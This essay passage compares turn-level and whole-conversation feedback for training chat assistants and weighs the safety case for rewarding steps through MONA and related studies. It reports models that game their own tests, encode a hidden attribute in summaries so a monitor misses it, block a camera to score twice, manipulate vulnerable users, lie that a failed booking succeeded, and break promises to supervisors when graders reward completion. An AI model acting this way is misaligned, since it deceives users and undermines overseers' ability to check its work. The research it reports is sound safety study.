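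*InterMT* trained models to predict these preferences, and those that learned from turn labels did so better than those that learned directly from whole-conversation labels. This seems to contradict the results with Gemini's lessons, but *InterMT* tested how well a model predicts human ratings, while Shani and colleagues tested the assistants that came out of training. A model that predicts turn ratings very well can still train a bad assistant if the raters prefer confident guesses to useful questions.

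Labels for whole conversations also helped predict labels for single turns, and vice versa. Predicting turn labels from conversation labels was easier, which *InterMT* attributes to people's overall preferences being more stable than their reactions to single turns. If this holds more widely, a developer could use some whole-conversation labels to help score individual replies.

The project's results are also a reason to distrust experiments that use a language model as the judge. Five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, predicted which of two candidates people had preferred. On average they were right only 50% to 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, on both single turns and whole conversations. Conversations with pictures may be especially hard to judge, and newer models may do better. Still, a model's judgment that one assistant is better is weak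 evidence that people would agree, until someone has compared the model's judgments with people's on the same kind of conversation.

Most public datasets couldn't support a comparison like this one, because their longer conversations come in pairs that differ only in the last reply. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn which last reply people prefer given what came before. But anything that depends only on the shared history cancels out when the two conversations are compared, and the pairs contain no example of a good third turn leading to a better ending than a bad one.

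In *MUSIC*, Li and colleagues tried to fill this gap without human raters. They took the beginnings of existing conversations and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue each one twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. The assistant answered the user normally in one continuation, but in the other it answered a slightly different request at every turn, to make that conversation worse. They added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on the mixture.

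At each turn of a new conversation, an assistant wrote up to eight replies and the reward model chose one. Gemini preferred the conversations produced with the new reward model to those produced with one trained on the ordinary pairs alone. Accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Learning about longer conversations therefore didn't make the model worse at judging single replies.

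But the same version of Gemini wrote the extra pairs and judged the results, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences in particular. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of differences across several turns from the effect of adding 31,000 pairs. Adding the same number of synthetic pairs that differ only in the last reply would have separated the two. Because the worse assistant fails at every turn, these pairs also don't teach a reward model to recognise a single early mistake that spoils an otherwise good conversation.

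### The same people and the same hours

None of these experiments gave the same people equal time to produce turn labels and whole-conversation labels, trained an assistant on each, and had real users compare the two. Without such a comparison, nobody can say which kind of human label trains a better assistant for the same amount of labeling time.

Turn choices produce more labels than comparisons of whole conversations for the same amount of reading. Someone who chooses between two replies at each of ten turns reads 20 replies, as does someone who compares two ten-turn conversations. If each reply has 300 words, either task takes about 24 minutes of reading, but the first yields ten labels and the second only one. A comparison of whole conversations would have to be about as useful for training as ten turn choices to justify the reading time.

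Collecting more single-turn labels may not help if raters share a bias. If most of them undervalue clarifying questions, ten times as many labels will only train the assistant to guess more consistently instead of asking. Turn labels are probably better when raters can judge a reply from the turn itself, as with a clear factual mistake, but a smaller number of whole-conversation labels could be worth more when a reply's value depends on what the user says next.

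Judging replies by conversation outcomes avoids the rater's bias but takes many conversations when a single reply makes little difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a reply raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, a developer needs about 20 conversations with that reply and 20 without it. If the reply raises the rate only from 50% to 55%, the developer needs about 1,560 of each. Jia and colleagues' theorem suggests that in some settings outcomes may, in principle, contain enough information to train on, but few developers can pay thousands of people to repeat the same conversation.

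This is why simulated users are attractive and why their mistakes matter. The simulated users in CollabLLM's training were given their goals before the conversation began. A real tenant may not realise until the fourth message that they want to stay on good terms with the landlord. An assistant trained only with users whose goals are fixed gets no reward for helping someone discover what they want.

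## Is there a safety reason to reward steps even where outcomes train better?

Even if training on the outcomes of conversations produced the most helpful assistant, some researchers would still prefer to reward single steps, because an assistant rewarded only for an outcome may reach it in any way that works. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfying a tenant could help to get the deposit back, or it could persuade the tenant that the landlord was right to keep it. An assistant that needs a person's approval for every reply has less reason to try such persuasion, as long as that person would notice and object.

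### Why the route matters

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun, makes this argument by contrasting systems that developers tune according to results with systems built from steps that people understand and can judge one by one. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, without needing to have seen similar telescopes succeed.

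A developer could train an AI business adviser on outcomes or on steps. An adviser trained on outcomes learns from the company's returns and makes decisions that look good in hindsight. One trained on steps imitates decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance. Training on steps doesn't require waiting years for results, and it gives the adviser no measure of results to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that such measures never fully separate what seems good from what is good. Once a system is capable enough, corrupting the measurement may be easier than doing the work.

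They also explain why developers might reward outcomes anyway. Tuning a whole system to a measured result almost always improves that result, even if the separate steps stop making sense. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones that people had designed piece by piece.

In 2023, OpenAI argued that its step labels for mathematics trained a model to reason in ways that people endorse, while feedback on answers could reward bad reasoning. The step labels also gave better results, so OpenAI hoped that developers wouldn't have to give up performance for safety. The later success of training on checkable answers alone makes that less certain. People can also endorse a model's written reasoning without knowing what else it conveys.

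### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety argument into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase all the rewards that follow it, but MONA replaces the later rewards with someone's forecast:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

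MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer, a person or another model, predicts how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. This prediction is close to the step's advantage, but it doesn't use what happens after the step.

Suppose the tenant rates the whole conversation at the end. The assistant could begin with a candid forecast, or it could say that landlords almost never return deposits, so that the tenant will be delighted to get any money back. An overseer who knows that the second answer is too gloomy will approve of it less than the candid forecast.

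| First reply | Overseer's approval | Expected final rating | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gloomy forecast | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours the gloomy forecast because it leads to a higher final rating. Under MONA, that rating affects only how the assistant learns to write its last reply, so training favours the candid forecast.

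Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. The model earned one reward if its tests were valid and correct and another if its solution passed them, but none for making the tests demanding. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. If every test has the same right answer, for example, a solution that always gives that answer will pass.

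The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both versions received the same rewards. The only difference was that, under MONA, the reward for passing the tests didn't affect how the model learned to write them. The researchers had designed the task to make cheating easy to observe, and had told the model it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. So the experiment shows that the method can work, but it doesn't measure how often developers need it.

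Another of their experiments shows the downside more clearly. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor almost never found nationality mentioned in the summaries.

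The model had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone. One applicant had $355 a year left after expenses. When the application said the applicant was Welsh, the summary praised a very low debt-to-income ratio. When only the nationality was changed to English, the summary warned of an extremely low margin. A reader could have approved either summary. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

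The developer didn't want the extra accuracy in this case, but losing it could matter elsewhere. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would first try better monitoring.

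### How far the overseer can see

In conversation, the problem with an overseer's foresight would probably be more ordinary. Raters seem to undervalue clarifying questions, and trained students often disagreed about which step had ruined a task. An assistant trained only on such people's approval would learn their mistakes.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice.

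| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with the learned overseer didn't cheat, but it rarely did anything useful either. It trained for 1,536 steps, which is probably too few to judge the method fairly, since the original work used about a million. The first two rows come from that original work. In its experiments, approval with a lot of random error still worked if the agent could also learn from rewards a few steps ahead, but the cheating returned when the agent learned from rewards too far ahead.

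Farquhar and colleagues found that improving the overseer's forecasts by checking what happens after each step can undo the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, they set the approval for a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality in a way that the copy picked up.

So scoring each turn doesn't make training safer in this sense if the scores come from results, as they do in CollabLLM and ITPO. Either method could reward the gloomy forecast to the tenant if that kind of turn tends to lead to a good rating. Choosing between whole conversations has the same problem, because it rewards any early turn that helps its conversation get chosen.

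Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight ratings for this reason. They would rather use foresight and deal with single-step tricks in other ways. For today's assistants, the evidence seems to favour hindsight. The shopping chatbot that invented a television's resolution needed only one false claim to make the sale, and MONA does nothing about such claims unless the overseer catches them.

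### A single reply can do the harm

In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah base the method on the assumptions that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that cheating within one step is usually less dangerous than cheating across several. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and has less effect on the world. They expect most one-step cheating to be useless rather than harmful.

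Both assumptions are doubtful for conversation. People haven't agreed much more about single turns than about whole conversations, and one reply can do serious harm to the person reading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told an assistant they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and some rated the assistant well if it encouraged them. The assistant behaved safely at first but soon learned to encourage them.

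The model still learned to give harmful encouragement when only 2% of users rewarded it. It identified those users from clues in what it had read about them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no worse than before training. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice.

These conversations had only one reply from the assistant, so there were no later rewards for MONA to cut off. If the user's rating serves as the approval, MONA is the same as ordinary training here. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards. It doesn't remove the incentive to win approval for the current step, even by misleading the person who gives it, and they name sycophancy as a problem MONA can't solve.

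Harm can also build up over a longer conversation without the assistant planning it or using one reply to set up the next. If the tenant approves each time the assistant takes their side, the assistant will keep doing so, and the tenant may end up much angrier with the landlord than at the start.

Language models played the users in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers instructed some of these models to reward harmful advice. So we can't tell how many real users would reward such advice. But the 2% result means the number doesn't have to be large, and the GPT-4o update showed that thumbs ratings from real users can contribute to a similar, milder problem.

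### Would a separate overseer help?

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the user approve the replies. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the outside annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators write the messages themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because their messages give the model information about them. It would presumably also be weaker if a single language model judged every reply, since a trick that worked on that model would work every time.

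Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings, but first had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful. This filter often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably prevent it. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a similar compromise, in which predicted results are used only to choose between actions that already look good to a person.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Without the filter, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. The judge was worse at recognising this. A fairer test of MONA's idea would take all of the reward from the separate overseer and leave the user's rating out of training.

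But then the assistant might learn to please the overseer at the user's expense. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy read that the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

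| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late in training. The late version's honesty depended mostly on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. When the documents described the grader and users as preferring different, harmless coding styles, later versions also followed the grader's preference more often than earlier ones did. These results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may think about graders in such tasks but try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat.

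They suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause. Results from two other models give this some support. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks with rewards for passing tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the grader's influence over the first model's behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and over the second's from 2 to 15. But none of these experiments included a model trained on step approval. Such a model also has a grader and might learn to tailor its behaviour to that grader in the same way, though it would have less reason to plan several steps ahead to do so, which is the part of the problem that MONA addresses.

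A separate overseer therefore makes most sense for questions where users are easily swayed, such as whether a reply is true or merely flattering. Users would still judge whether the reply fits their goal. The booking example shows that the overseer would also need to see failed tool calls and watch for new tricks.

Developers can still use outcomes to evaluate a model without using them as rewards. In the coding experiment, only the tests that the researchers had held back showed which model had really improved. Similarly, a developer could train an assistant on approval of its replies, ask a sample of users weeks later how things had turned out, and use their answers only to check the finished assistant. Repeatedly releasing whichever version got the best answers would also favour assistants that influence users, but much more slowly than training on every conversation would.
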